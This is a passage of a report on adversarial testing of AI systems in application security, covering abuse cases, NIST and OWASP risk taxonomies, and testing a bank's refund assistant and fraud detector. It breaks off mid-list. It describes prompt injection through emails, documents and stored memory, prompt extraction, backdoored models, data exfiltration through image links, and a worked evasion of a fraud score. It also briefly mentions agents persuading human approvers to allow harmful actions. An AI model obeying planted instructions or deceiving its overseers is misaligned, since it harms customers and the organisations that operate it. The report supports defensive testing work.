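# Adversarial testing of AI models in enterprise application security, and the evidence that it is growing

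## What adversarial testing of AI models means in application security

Adversarial testing of AI models means attacking a machine-learning model, or an application that contains one, to find its weaknesses before an intruder does. The tester plays an attacker and tries to make the system do something its owner forbids. For example, a tester might try to get a fraudulent payment past a bank's fraud detector or persuade an online shop's chatbot to reveal another customer's address. Organisations that build or buy such systems have begun to run these tests inside the programmes that already test their other software, and much of the vocabulary comes from those programmes.

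### Application security programmes and their tests

An application security programme is an organisation's ongoing effort to prevent, find and fix security flaws in the software it builds or buys. Most rely on a few familiar kinds of test. Code scanning tools search source code for dangerous patterns, such as a database query that includes whatever a user typed. Functional security tests check that a protective feature works as specified, for instance that an account locks after five wrong passwords. In a penetration test, a skilled person attacks the running application, usually within an agreed time and scope, and reports how far they got.

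Some programmes also use fuzzing, which means sending random or malformed data to an application to try to crash it. The Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM) from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, recommends fuzzing partly because it involves no preconceptions about how a system behaves. That advantage is smaller when the target is an AI model, because a model seldom crashes on strange input. It usually returns an answer that looks much like any other, so the tester must decide beforehand which answers count as failures.

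Functional tests have a different limitation, because they start from what the software is supposed to do. A developer may assume that nobody can enter more than fifty characters in a form because the web page prevents it, but an attacker can skip the page and send the request directly. To find such flaws, someone has to write down what an attacker would want and might do to get it.

### The abuse case, from 1999 to the present

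Such a description is an abuse case, a written account of how someone could misuse a system, from which a tester can build a test. McDermott and Fox (1999) proposed the method in *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*. Market pressure was pushing developers with no security training to build security features, and the mathematical models that specialists used were too difficult for them. McDermott and Fox therefore adapted the "use case", a short description of one complete interaction with a system, such as a customer inserting a bank card, typing a PIN and reading the balance. An abuse case also describes a complete interaction, but one that harms the system, a participant or someone else with a stake in the system.

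McDermott and Fox call an interaction an abuse case only if it results in harm. Revealing a session key (a temporary secret that protects a conversation between two computers) to the wrong person does not qualify by itself, because nobody has yet used the key to read a message or alter a record. The interaction does qualify if it also includes posting the key on a public website.

They also wanted a description of the attacker's resources, skills and long-term objectives. Their worked example was an internet-based laboratory in which students practise attacks and defences. One of its imagined intruders, the "Script Kiddie", works alone with other people's tools and will spend about 24 hours on a system. Another, the "Nazgul", has superior skills and an organisation's budget, and may spend up to 90 days. The defence needed depends on the attacker, so a 40-bit encryption key might be enough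 against the Script Kiddie but useless against the Nazgul. Each abuse case also lists the privileges the attacker might exploit, starting with the minimum needed to cause the harm, since anyone with total control of a machine can cause any harm.

McDermott and Fox suggested treating an abuse case as a family of test cases. The organisation assembles a team with the same skills and resources as the imagined attacker and has it attack the system. If the team fails, that is evidence against the abuse case, though the strength of the evidence depends on how hard the team tried. McDermott and Fox said their experience was limited, left their models deliberately ambiguous and incomplete, and considered them unsuitable for systems that need high assurance.

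General guidance on software testing now includes the method. OWASP SAMM recommends that organisations write misuse and abuse cases and derive concrete security tests from them, above all to find flaws in business logic. One of its examples is a password-reset form. If the form responds differently to registered and unregistered email addresses, an attacker can submit thousands of addresses and learn who has an account. Another is a share-trading application that lets customers lock in a price in the morning, hold the transaction open all day, and complete it only if the price has moved in their favour. A code scanner would probably miss both flaws, because every line of code may do what its developer intended.

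SAMM also sets criteria for doing this well. Important business functions should have abuse cases, the imagined attackers should have clear motives, and the weaknesses that testers find should become security requirements. Organisations rate themselves on a four-step scale that runs from "no" to "most or all of the time". It is unclear how many reach the upper steps. van Deursen and Cannegieter, writing in a magazine for requirements engineers, judged that such cases were still not in common use, despite their age and benefits. (They reserve "abuse case" for outsiders and "misuse case" for legitimate users, a distinction that many practitioners ignore.)

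The 1999 definition and SAMM's guidance do not depend on how software reaches its decisions, so both apply to AI unchanged. Suppose a shop connects a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, to its payment system so that the model can answer complaints and issue refunds. A language model with tools of this kind is called an agent. The abuse case might describe a customer with no technical skill and a few hours to try, who wants a refund for a parcel that did arrive. The tests would include a made-up story of hardship, a forged note from a manager, and an attached document containing hidden instructions for the model. Hiding instructions in this way is known as prompt injection.

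The same generality makes AI testing hard to count. An organisation can write abuse cases for all of its important software and never test an AI model, so a figure for abuse-case testing does not by itself measure AI testing.

### How a trained model differs from ordinary code

The thing under test does change, however. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines its field as attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine-learning systems. This has three consequences for a tester.

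The first concerns where behaviour comes from. In an ordinary payment system, a developer might write a rule that any transfer above £10,000 needs a second approval. A tester can read the rule and try £9,999 and £10,001. A trained fraud detector has no such written rule. Training adjusts a large set of numbers until the model makes few errors on past payments, and any resulting rule exists only in those numbers. Testers and attackers both have to find the boundary by probing it. Attackers may practise evasion, which means altering an input until the model gives the wrong answer. They may also act much earlier, by tampering with the training data or with a ready-made model that the organisation later downloads. A review of the application's own code would reveal neither.

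A second consequence is that outputs can vary. A fraud detector will normally give the same payment the same score every time, but most language-model products choose their words partly at random, so two identical requests may receive different answers. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, a NIST workshop in May 2026 identified this variability as an obstacle to forensic work, since investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. It also means that a single passed test, which is good evidence that an account lockout works, is weak evidence that a chatbot resists an attack. If an attack succeeds in 5% of attempts, each independent of the others, a tester who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing no success, and would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

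Flaws in a trained model are also harder to repair. When a penetration tester finds an unsafe database query, a developer can rewrite it so that the user's text is never run as a command, and a retest can confirm the fix. A trained model may have no line of code to correct. Its owner can retrain it or filter its inputs and outputs, but a reworded attack may still get through. Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no formal security proofs like those in cryptography, and that organisations tend to adopt defences because they appear to work in practice. Some theoretical results also set limits on what common defences can achieve. The most reliable fixes are therefore often outside the model. If the shop's payment system blocks every automatic refund above £50, an attacker cannot get a single automatic refund of £500, however the request is worded.

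AI applications still need the older tests, because they still have login pages, databases and network connections. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a January 2026 notice from the institute's centre for AI standards, separates the risks that agents share with other software, such as faulty authentication, from those that arise when a model's output drives software functions. This second group includes hostile text that a model reads, models that someone has already corrupted, and models that take damaging actions with no attacker present. A programme that tested for only one group would miss risks in the other.

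The terminology is still changing. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition of the taxonomy that focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. The draft uses "SI systems" where the 2025 edition used "AI systems"; as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains, the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". Both terms refer to the same class of technology.

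### Three activities called "AI security"

People use the phrase "AI security" for at least three kinds of work, which differ in what the tester examines.

| Activity | What is under examination | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking an organisation's own AI systems | A model and the application around it | A tester tries to talk a refund agent into paying for a parcel that arrived |
| Checking code that AI has written | Ordinary source code | A scanner finds an unsafe database query in a coding assistant's work |
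| Using AI to attack or defend other software | Any application or network | A language model searches a website for flaws, or sorts alerts for a security team |

This report covers the first row of the table. NIST divides the field somewhat differently. Its preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile, released in December 2025, has three focus areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. The first corresponds to the first row of the table, and the other two both belong in the third. AI-written code has no focus area of its own. The draft takes a broad view of AI systems. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* lists predictive analytics and recommendation engines alongside language models and agents. Adversarial testing is equally broad and applies to fraud detectors as well as chatbots.

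NIST draws its areas as overlapping circles, and the activities in the table overlap too. A tester may use one language model to write thousands of attacks on another. That is adversarial testing of an AI system, because the category depends on the target rather than the attacker's tools. By the same reasoning, scanning a chatbot's source code for a forgotten password is ordinary application security, even though the product contains AI. These distinctions affect statistics, because a manager who says in a survey that the company "uses AI in security testing" could mean any row of the table.

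### Security failures and harmful output

The term "AI red teaming" is also ambiguous. In security, it means an exercise in which people, programs or both act as attackers against an AI system, typically through many adversarial tests. Others use the term more broadly. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues describes red teaming as a structured effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system, including undesirable behaviour and the risk of misuse. Under that definition, a red team could test only whether a chatbot will produce racist jokes, without ever trying to access customer data.

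Security testers check whether an attacker can defeat the owner's controls, for example to read private records, trigger a forbidden payment or shut down a service. Testers looking for harmful output check whether the system produces offensive, dangerous or false material, whether or not anyone is attacking it. A chatbot that discloses a stranger's address to a clever questioner fails a security test even if it does so politely, while one that insults a customer unprompted fails only a test for harmful output.

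Security and harmful output overlap in the jailbreak, an attack in which a user gets around the restrictions on what a model may output. Bypassing the restrictions is a security problem, and the resulting text, such as instructions for making a weapon, can be harmful. Vassilev and colleagues cover such cases by adding misuse to the traditional security violations of availability, integrity and privacy. They exclude failures that occur without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. An attacker can also make a model produce harmful output for other users, for instance by planting text in a product review that causes a shop's chatbot to abuse everyone who asks about the product.

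NIST may preserve the distinction in its incident response guidance. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, because a technically secure system can still do harm. The difficulty for an application security team is that one exercise, with one name and one budget, may include both kinds of test, and the total number of "findings" may combine stolen records with rude replies.

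We therefore need to know what adversarial tests of AI models can find when a model's behaviour comes from data and may change from one attempt to the next. We also need to know whether application security programmes are using these tests more, as a reported doubling among the firms in one industry study would suggest.

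## Which parts of an AI system can be attacked

A system's attack surface is the set of points where someone can influence it or extract something from it. In an ordinary web application, these are mostly forms, network interfaces and third-party libraries. An AI system has all of these, plus the data used to build the model, the model file, and everything the model reads while it runs.

### How NIST and OWASP sort the attacks

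The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Three of the goals are traditional in computer security. An attacker may breach confidentiality by learning a secret, integrity by making the system do the wrong thing, or availability by stopping other people from using it. Vassilev and colleagues call the first "privacy" and include secrets about the model itself. Attackers can have a fourth goal with models that generate text or images, which is to misuse them, as in a jailbreak.

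Capabilities are the things an attacker controls. For predictive models, which output a class or a score, the taxonomy lists control of training data, the model's internal numbers, the inputs it receives in use and its source code, plus the ability to send it queries. The sixth item, "label limit", is a restriction, since the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels. For generative models, the taxonomy lists control of training data, the model and queries, plus "resource control", the power to alter documents or web pages that the model will read.

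An attacker's knowledge of a system ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about it, to black-box, where the attacker can do little more than use it. A customer attacking a bank's AI assistant would normally have black-box knowledge, while an employee who has read the assistant's instructions would be somewhere in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but testing with it shows how a system would fare in the worst case.

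OWASP instead publishes ranked lists of risks. The current list for applications built on large language models dates from August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that it starts with prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (giving a model too much power to act) and ends with improper output handling in tenth place. A separate list for agents appeared in December 2025, and *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) matched most of the list's entries to an incident. Neither list is meant for fraud detectors and other predictive models, but OWASP's AI Exchange, a continuously updated guide, covers all types of AI.

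The rankings can help check that a test plan has not missed anything, but they are a poor guide to how likely each attack is. OWASP (2026) describes the new language-model list as grounded in thousands of real incidents, but the order also reflects practitioners' votes. Prompt injection came first despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The security vendor Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that misinformation ranked far higher in the incident record than in the vote. Sources differ on which risk had the closest match between votes and incidents. Invicti names sensitive information disclosure, while Michael Bargury of Zenity, quoted in a press release from OWASP (2026), names excessive agency.

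### A bank's customer assistant

A bank, for example, might use a language model to build a customer assistant that reads customers' emails, searches the bank's policy documents, and can issue refunds of up to 200 euros without a person's approval. The assistant also keeps short notes about each customer for later conversations and writes case summaries that staff read in a web browser. The bank rents the model from a supplier and sends requests to it over the internet.

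| Entry point | Assets at risk | Forbidden outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's model | Every decision the assistant makes | A hidden trigger phrase switches the assistant to an attacker's instructions |
| Customer emails and attachments | The bank's money and other customers' records | The assistant pays a refund that policy does not allow, or reveals a stranger's data |
| Policy documents | The correctness of refund decisions | The assistant applies a rule that the bank never adopted |
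| Stored notes about customers | Later conversations | Text planted in March changes a decision in June |
| The refund tool | The bank's money | A refund exceeds 200 euros or goes to the wrong account |
| Replies and case summaries | Staff accounts and customer data | A browser runs code that an attacker put into a summary |
| The assistant's network interface | The service and its running costs | A stranger uses the assistant without logging in, or overloads it |

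Each row can supply several abuse cases. The rest of the attack surface is easiest to follow in the order that people build and use an AI system.

### Before the system goes live

Poisoning means tampering with the training data, the training process or the model itself so that the model later misbehaves. Suppose the bank also trains its own fraud detector on past payments. A gang could send hundreds of small, unremarkable payments to one account so that the detector learns to classify it as safe, then move stolen money through that account. The gang needs to control only its own payments. The detector's error is a failure of integrity. Cruder poisoning makes the model inaccurate for everybody, which is a failure of availability.

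Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, but they list cases of it. Attackers sent millions of emails to try to train Google's Gmail filter to let malicious mail through. Someone submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, and caused it to misclassify that family. Both systems kept learning from new material after release, so outsiders could add to the training data by using the product.

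Attackers can also target the training data of large language models, because developers collect text from all over the web. Some training datasets are lists of web addresses rather than stored copies of the pages. An attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace the pages before the next developer downloads them.

Attackers can also target the finished model. Many organisations download models trained by someone else, and an attacker who controls the file or its supplier can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word or pattern. A backdoor first compromises the model's integrity, but it could equally leak data or shut down a service. Researchers have built backdoors that survive fine-tuning (further training for a particular job) and additional safety training.

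Backdoors are difficult for a buyer to find because the model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests pass. Organisations also often compress a model by storing its numbers at lower precision so that it runs more cheaply, and Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which the full-precision model appeared harmless but the compressed one was not. A team that tests only the full-precision model can therefore miss harmful behaviour in the compressed model it deploys.

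### What the model receives and reads

Anyone who can send input to a running model can attack it. In an evasion attack, the attacker controls only the input and alters it to get a wrong answer, which compromises the integrity of the model's output. The altered input usually still looks normal to a person. Researchers have altered stop signs so that image classifiers labeled them as speed limit signs. Similarly, a thief can evade a fraud detector by splitting one large transfer into several ordinary-looking ones.

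With language models, the comparable attack is prompt injection. An application sends the model its developer's instructions together with text from outside. The model has no separate channel for instructions, so outside text can act as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to SQL injection, the decades-old attack in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. A customer might tell the bank's assistant that management has approved all refunds today and that the assistant need not check receipts. According to OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the attacker may gain access to functions, run commands in connected systems or influence decisions, and can also hide instructions in an image.

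Ordinary queries can also expose secrets, which is a failure of confidentiality. There are three common forms:

- **Model extraction** uses queries to learn a model's structure or internal numbers, or to build a copy that performs similarly. The copy has commercial value, and it also gives the attacker something to study closely before attacking the original.
- **Membership inference** establishes whether a particular record was in the training data. If a bank trained a model only on customers who had missed loan payments, this would reveal that a named person had missed one.
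- **Prompt extraction** recovers the developer's hidden instructions. In one set of experiments that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a few fixed requests, such as asking the model to repeat the whole conversation, recovered more than 60% of prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

Attackers can also make an AI system unavailable by sending requests that take little effort to write but a lot of computation to answer. OWASP calls this unbounded consumption and moved it from tenth place to sixth in its 2026 list.

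An attacker can target an assistant without using it by putting instructions in something the assistant will read. This is called indirect prompt injection. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to the model along with the user's question. An attacker who controls one of those passages can use it to inject instructions. The victim is often the user, such as a customer who forwards a shop's receipt to the bank's assistant, unaware that the shop has hidden instructions in it.

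Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack in which a single crafted document in the collection served several different aims. Planted text can threaten all three properties. It can make the assistant misstate a refund rule, forward private emails to an outsider, or disable the service for the customer by instructing the model not to use its search function. The bank's emails are far more exposed than its policy documents, since anyone can send an email but only staff should be able to edit policy. That difference disappears if staff paste outside text into policy documents without checking it.

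Stored memory allows an attack to take effect in a later conversation. Assistants that remember earlier conversations save some of what they read and feed it back to the model later. *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (2025) describes attacks that exploit this and reports that they can survive a system reset. The attacker must get the assistant to save text of the attacker's choosing, such as a note that a customer "has been cleared for refunds without receipts". The note has no effect until the customer's next request, perhaps months later, so a tester who examines one conversation at a time would miss the attack. These attacks usually compromise integrity, but confidentiality is also at risk if the assistant mixes up different customers' notes.

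### What the model can do

When a model can use tools, a wrong answer can lead to a wrong action. An attacker seldom controls a refund tool directly, but can gain whatever the tool is able to do by influencing what the model enters in its fields, such as the amount and the account number. Attacks on a refund tool usually compromise integrity, because money moves when it should not. A tool that looks up customer records puts confidentiality at risk, and one that can close accounts threatens availability.

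The 200-euro limit shows why testers need to examine the tool separately from the model. If the limit is only written in the model's instructions, a successful prompt injection can remove it. A limit in the payment system, like the shop's £50 cap, would still apply, but 50 refunds of 200 euros would still total 10,000 euros. OWASP's AI Exchange advises developers not to give a generative model direct control over access. Bargury similarly recommends limiting what a fooled agent can reach.

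Attackers can also compromise the tools an agent connects to, or steal the credentials it uses. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite an exploit of GitHub's connection to agents through MCP, a common standard for linking models to tools. In that case, the danger comes from a component the agent's owner chose to trust.

The last part of the attack surface is the model's output. Other programs may display this text on a web page or run it as a command, so an attacker who can influence the text can attack those programs. A reply from the bank's assistant might contain a link to an image on the attacker's server, with a customer's account number hidden in the address. When the browser fetches the image, it sends the number to the attacker, and confidentiality fails. If a case summary contains code that a staff member's browser runs, integrity fails as well. Output can also mislead people. The agent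 list includes cases where a confident, polished explanation persuades a human operator to approve a harmful action, so testing should also cover any requirement for human approval.

### One flaw under several headings

These schemes often classify the same flaw differently. The table applies them to the bank's assistant.

| Flaw | NIST taxonomy | OWASP list for language models (2026) | OWASP list for agents |
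|---|---|---|---|
| A planted policy document changes refund decisions | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection, or vector and embedding weaknesses | Memory and context poisoning |
| The supplier's model contains a backdoor | Supply chain attack, by model poisoning | Supply chain, or data and model poisoning | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| The refund tool accepts any amount | No category of its own | Excessive agency | Tool misuse and exploitation |
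| Another program runs part of a summary as a command | A possible result of prompt injection | Improper output handling | Unexpected code execution |
| The assistant invents a rule with no attacker involved | Out of scope | Misinformation | No direct equivalent |

The disagreements arise because NIST classifies attacks and considers what the attacker controls, whereas the OWASP lists collect risks, including attacks (prompt injection), design weaknesses (excessive agency) and bad results (misinformation). One incident can therefore fall under several headings. If hidden text in an email causes a 5,000-euro refund, it is classified under NIST's taxonomy as an indirect prompt injection that violated integrity, but it could fit either the first or the third entry in OWASP's language-model list.

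The entries also vary in breadth. The summary of the agent list in Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* puts poisoned document stores, memory and the model's current working text into a single entry. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives excessive privilege as one of three causes of tool misuse, while the language-model list gives excessive agency its own entry. Definitions of prompt injection differ too. Infosecurity Magazine's account of the 2026 definition includes legitimate users who change the model's behaviour by accident, whereas NIST is concerned with attackers. Model extraction, which NIST counts as a privacy attack, is not among the ten headings of the language-model list.

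As a result, two teams could test the same assistant and find the same flaws but report different totals in each category. To compare their reports, a reader would need a description of each attack, including what the attacker controlled and which forbidden outcome followed.

### Which flaws are specific to AI

NIST leaves conventional attacks on the surrounding platform to other taxonomies, and the AI Exchange lists threats that are not specific to AI separately. Neither boundary is easy to apply to a particular finding. One practical test is whether the flaw would remain if the model were replaced with ordinary fixed code that does roughly the same job. If it would, the flaw is not specific to AI.

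Prompt injection clearly passes the test. If a conventional program replaced the bank's assistant and took the order number and amount from a form, a sentence telling it to ignore its instructions would be just another string of characters. Ordinary code can also confuse data with commands, as in SQL injection, but a developer can keep the two apart in a database query and check that the separation holds. Language models do not yet offer an equally reliable separation.

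A malicious model file can carry two kinds of attack, and one file can contain both. The first is a hidden program, which some file formats can run on the computer that opens them. This is an ordinary software flaw, because an attacker could hide the same program in any downloaded library, and existing scanners may catch it. The second is a backdoor in the model's learned numbers. This flaw is specific to AI, because it would not exist without the model, and a scanner that looks for malicious code would not recognise it.

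An over-privileged tool is an ordinary weakness by this test. If the refund tool accepts a request for 20,000 euros when the bank intended a maximum of 200, it will still do so after fixed code replaces the model. But the model changes how easily someone can exploit the flaw. Fixed code would request 20,000 euros only if a programmer had written a path that allowed it, whereas an attacker may be able to prompt a language model to request that amount. The attack combines an AI-specific route with an ordinary weakness, so a report needs to include both to explain it fully.

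The most obvious case is an interface that lets anyone use the assistant without logging in. This is a conventional flaw, and a conventional penetration test should find it. The consequences can still be specific to AI, because a stranger with unlimited access can send the thousands of queries that model extraction may need.

No fixed program could really answer free-form complaints, so the replacement imagined in this test is always somewhat artificial, and two testers may imagine different ones. The test also counts fewer systems as AI than some guidance does. The AI Exchange, for example, includes rule-based systems and even statistical lookup tables. The test is most useful for single weaknesses, so for a complete attack the tester has to apply it to each step.

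### When a supplier provides the model

An organisation that rents its model can leave only part of the security work to the supplier. Many organisations rent, and the AI Exchange describes training or fine-tuning a generative model in-house as uncommon because of the cost and expertise required. The supplier controls the original training data and the model file, and can train the model to resist prompt injection, which helps every customer.

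The bank controls most of the rest. It decides who can write to the assistant, which documents the assistant searches, what it remembers, which programs receive its output and what the refund tool will accept. The supplier cannot test these parts because it has never seen them, and it does not know that a 201-euro refund is forbidden. Vassilev and colleagues point out that building a model into an application can create new ways to attack it and put the application's own data at risk.

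Responsibility can also shift without anyone planning it. If the bank fine-tunes the rented model on old customer emails, it now has a training set written by outsiders, which brings risks of poisoning and membership inference. If it replaces the rented model with a downloaded one, it also has to protect the model file.

The bank cannot inspect the supplier's training data or the model's internal numbers, so it can test for a backdoor only by sending inputs and hoping to hit the trigger. Beyond that, it depends on the supplier's assurances. The AI Exchange tells organisations that do not train their own models to make sure suppliers apply appropriate controls, and to limit the data and privileges the model receives. Those limits work even if the supplier's assurances are wrong.

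## How testers attack models that classify and score

A bank that trains its own fraud detector can test it more thoroughly than it can test a language model it rents, because the bank has the detector's training data and parameters. A predictive model like this can fail through evasion, poisoning, model extraction or membership inference, and each attack needs its own test.

### Evasion as a search

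An evasion test starts with an input that the model classifies correctly and looks for a permitted change that makes the model wrong. Researchers write this as an optimisation problem:

max L(f(x + d), y), with the size of d at most e

Here x is the original input, such as the record of a fraudulent payment, y is its correct label ("fraud"), f is the model and d is the attacker's change to x. L is the loss, a measure of error that is close to zero when the model confidently gives the right label. The attacker chooses d to raise the loss, which training lowered by adjusting the model.

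The meaning of the limit e depends on how the tester measures the size of a change. One common measure is the largest change to any single field, another is the straight-line distance between the old and new records, and a third is the number of altered fields. Under a limit of two altered fields, an attacker could change an amount from £450 to £1.

If testers have the model's parameters, they can calculate the gradient, which shows how quickly the loss rises or falls as each field changes. The Fast Gradient Sign Method calculates the gradient once and moves every field by e in whichever direction raises the loss, so the change is d = e × sign(gradient). For a model that adds up weighted fields, no other change within that limit raises the loss more. In a more complicated model, the best direction can change as the fields move, so projected gradient descent takes many small steps, recalculates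 the gradient after each one, and brings back any field whose total change exceeds e.

### A fraud score worked through

Suppose a bank scores payments with this formula:

s = 1.2a + 0.9n − 0.6g − 1.0

The amount a and the account age g are standardised, so each is measured in standard deviations above or below its average. The value of n is 1 for a new device and 0 for a familiar one. The logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), turns the score s into a probability of fraud, and the bank blocks any payment for which p is 0.5 or above.

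A fraudulent payment with a = 1.5, n = 1 and g = 0.5 scores 1.8 + 0.9 − 0.3 − 1.0 = 1.4. Its probability is 0.80, so the bank blocks it. The gradient shows that the loss rises when a and n fall and when g rises. With e = 0.8, the one-step method changes all three fields and lowers the probability to 0.32, but it sets n to 0.2, which is impossible because a device is either new or not. If the tester changes only a and g by 0.8, the score is 0.84 + 0.9 − 0.78 − 1.0 = −0.04, the probability is 0.49, and the payment passes.

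Whether a fraudster could carry out this attack depends on what the model's inputs represent. Suppose the average payment is £150 with a standard deviation of £200, and the average account is three years old with a standard deviation of two years. The attack then replaces a £450 payment from a four-year-old account with a £290 payment from a 5.6-year-old account. A fraudster can request a smaller payment but cannot make an account 19 months older overnight. At the account's real age, the £290 payment has a fraud probability of 0.61, so the bank still blocks it. To avoid being blocked, the payment would have to be below about £217.

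That is still a weakness, but it costs the fraudster more than half the payment. Two payments of £216 would recover most of the loss, so the tester also needs to check whether the bank notices the repetition. Taking over the victim's phone would set n to 0 and allow a payment of about £366, if the fraudster can manage the extra work. A realistic test must therefore limit the search to changes that a fraudster can control and that keep the fraud worthwhile.

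In OWASP's *AI security testing*, testers first define which inputs an attacker could create and which would get past other controls. They then search for as long as the relevant kind of attacker would be able and willing to. The system fails if they find a feasible input that causes unacceptable harm.

### Working from the model's answers

Gradient methods do not work on every model. Many fraud detectors use gradient-boosted trees, which combine many yes-or-no splits, so a tiny change in an input usually has no effect on the output. Gradient methods also require a model's parameters, which outsiders rarely have. In both cases, testers can use the model's outputs alone.

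If the system returns a probability, the tester can change one field at a time and watch the result. In the example, lowering a by 0.1 reduces the probability from 0.802 to 0.782, while raising g by 0.1 reduces it only to 0.792. Without seeing the formula, the tester can infer that the amount counts for about twice as much as account age. If the model uses decision trees, a change must be large enough to cross a split before it affects the probability.

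Other attacks need only the model's final decision. The Boundary Attack starts with an input that already gets the answer the attacker wants, then moves it towards the original input in random steps, rejecting any step that loses that answer. HopSkipJump needs fewer queries because it estimates the direction of the boundary. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is a small number when the target is an image classifier, but it is a lot for a fraudster if every query is a real payment from an account that the bank can freeze.

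A transfer attack lets testers avoid most queries to the real system. They train a substitute model on similar data, use its gradients to find inputs that fool it, and try those inputs on the real system. Researchers evaded Proofpoint's email protection this way. OWASP gives the example of a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester finds nothing harmful by querying the model directly, but then trains a substitute on a database of horse pictures and finds an input that causes a harmful error in both models, so the real model fails the test. Under OWASP's procedure, testers also check whether rate limits or monitoring would stop the search.

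### What realistic limits do to the results

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much such limits matter. They trained models on four public datasets covering card fraud, online payment fraud, simulated card fraud and loan defaults. They used a tenth of each dataset, held back a fifth of that sample for testing, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. Their main attack ran ten steps of a version of projected gradient descent against a small neural network, changing each field by at most 0.1.

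They handled the data's rules in three ways. The simplest ignored the rules during the attack and discarded invalid records afterwards. Another repaired the record after every step. For example, if the attack changed the size of a loan, the program recalculated the monthly instalment. The strictest also froze fields outside the attacker's control, such as credit-bureau records. The table gives the average number of valid records whose prediction changed. It omits the ordinary card-fraud data, whose anonymised fields had no meaningful rules to enforce.

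| Dataset | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Rules enforced during the attack | Rules enforced and fields frozen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Loan defaults | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payment fraud | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card fraud | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

A team that discarded invalid loan records afterwards would have found about four successful attacks and might have called the model safe. An attack that followed the rules from the start changed about a tenth of the roughly 26,800 test predictions. Freezing fields kept the number of changed predictions at about 2,830 and raised the share of valid records from 73% to 100%. With online payments, freezing fields removed nearly all of the successes, because the model relied heavily on information that the attacker could not alter.

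*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) found a similar problem with HopSkipJump, which produced invalid values in a category field when run without constraints. A constrained version produced values consistent with the logic of the data and took little extra time.

Zeng and colleagues counted any changed prediction, which can include a sound loan that the model now rejects. No borrower would want that outcome, so the study's numbers do not estimate how often criminals would succeed. The models were realistic, but no lender had deployed them. The strictest attack also did not cover XGBoost, the study's tree-based model and the type closest to common practice.

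The limit of 0.1 also doesn't measure the effort or expense a change would require of the attacker, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. In the bank's example, it would let the fraudster reduce the payment by only £20. It also appears too small to change a category, such as the type of card, because the repair step picks the category with the highest value, and an original value of 0.9 is still higher than an alternative of 0.1. Some researchers have tried to account for the attacker's effort or expense directly. *CaFA* (2025), for example, presents cost-aware attacks that obey database constraints.

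### What real attackers do

In laboratory attacks, researchers usually look for the smallest change that fools the model. A fraudster only needs a payment that passes and makes money, whether or not it resembles the original, and often has easier methods available.

Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. The sample excluded pages that the detector accepted with high confidence, so the researchers could not tell what attackers did on those pages.

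The identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or submitted deepfakes or pictures of others. US prosecutors later described a man who used wigs to verify fake driving licences in a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Gradient attacks show how fragile a model is, but a test plan should also include the simple tricks that fraud investigators already see, which OWASP calls heuristic attacks.

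### Testing for poisoning

Testers may want to know whether someone has already poisoned a model, or how much damage a future attempt could do.

To look for existing damage, testers run the model on trusted, correctly labelled examples and compare its performance with the agreed criteria and any previous version. They need only query access to the model and a test set that the attacker could not have altered. An unexplained drop below the criteria counts as a finding, although the cause may turn out to be an ordinary change in the data. This method usually catches poisoning that worsens a model's overall performance, but it can easily miss a backdoor.

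Testers need more access to find a backdoor. If they have the training data, they can look for clusters of unusual records, or remove records that make the model less accurate. If they have the model's parameters, they can try to reconstruct a pattern that pushes many different inputs into the same class. A pattern that reliably does this is a finding, but a failed search is weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor, because most of these methods were made for image classifiers with fixed triggers. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that, without further assumptions, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data.

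To estimate future damage, testers poison a copy of the system. They need the training data and the ability to retrain the model. For a gang that wants the bank to trust a particular account, the test could run as follows:

1. Train a clean model and record how many fraudulent transfers to the account it blocks.
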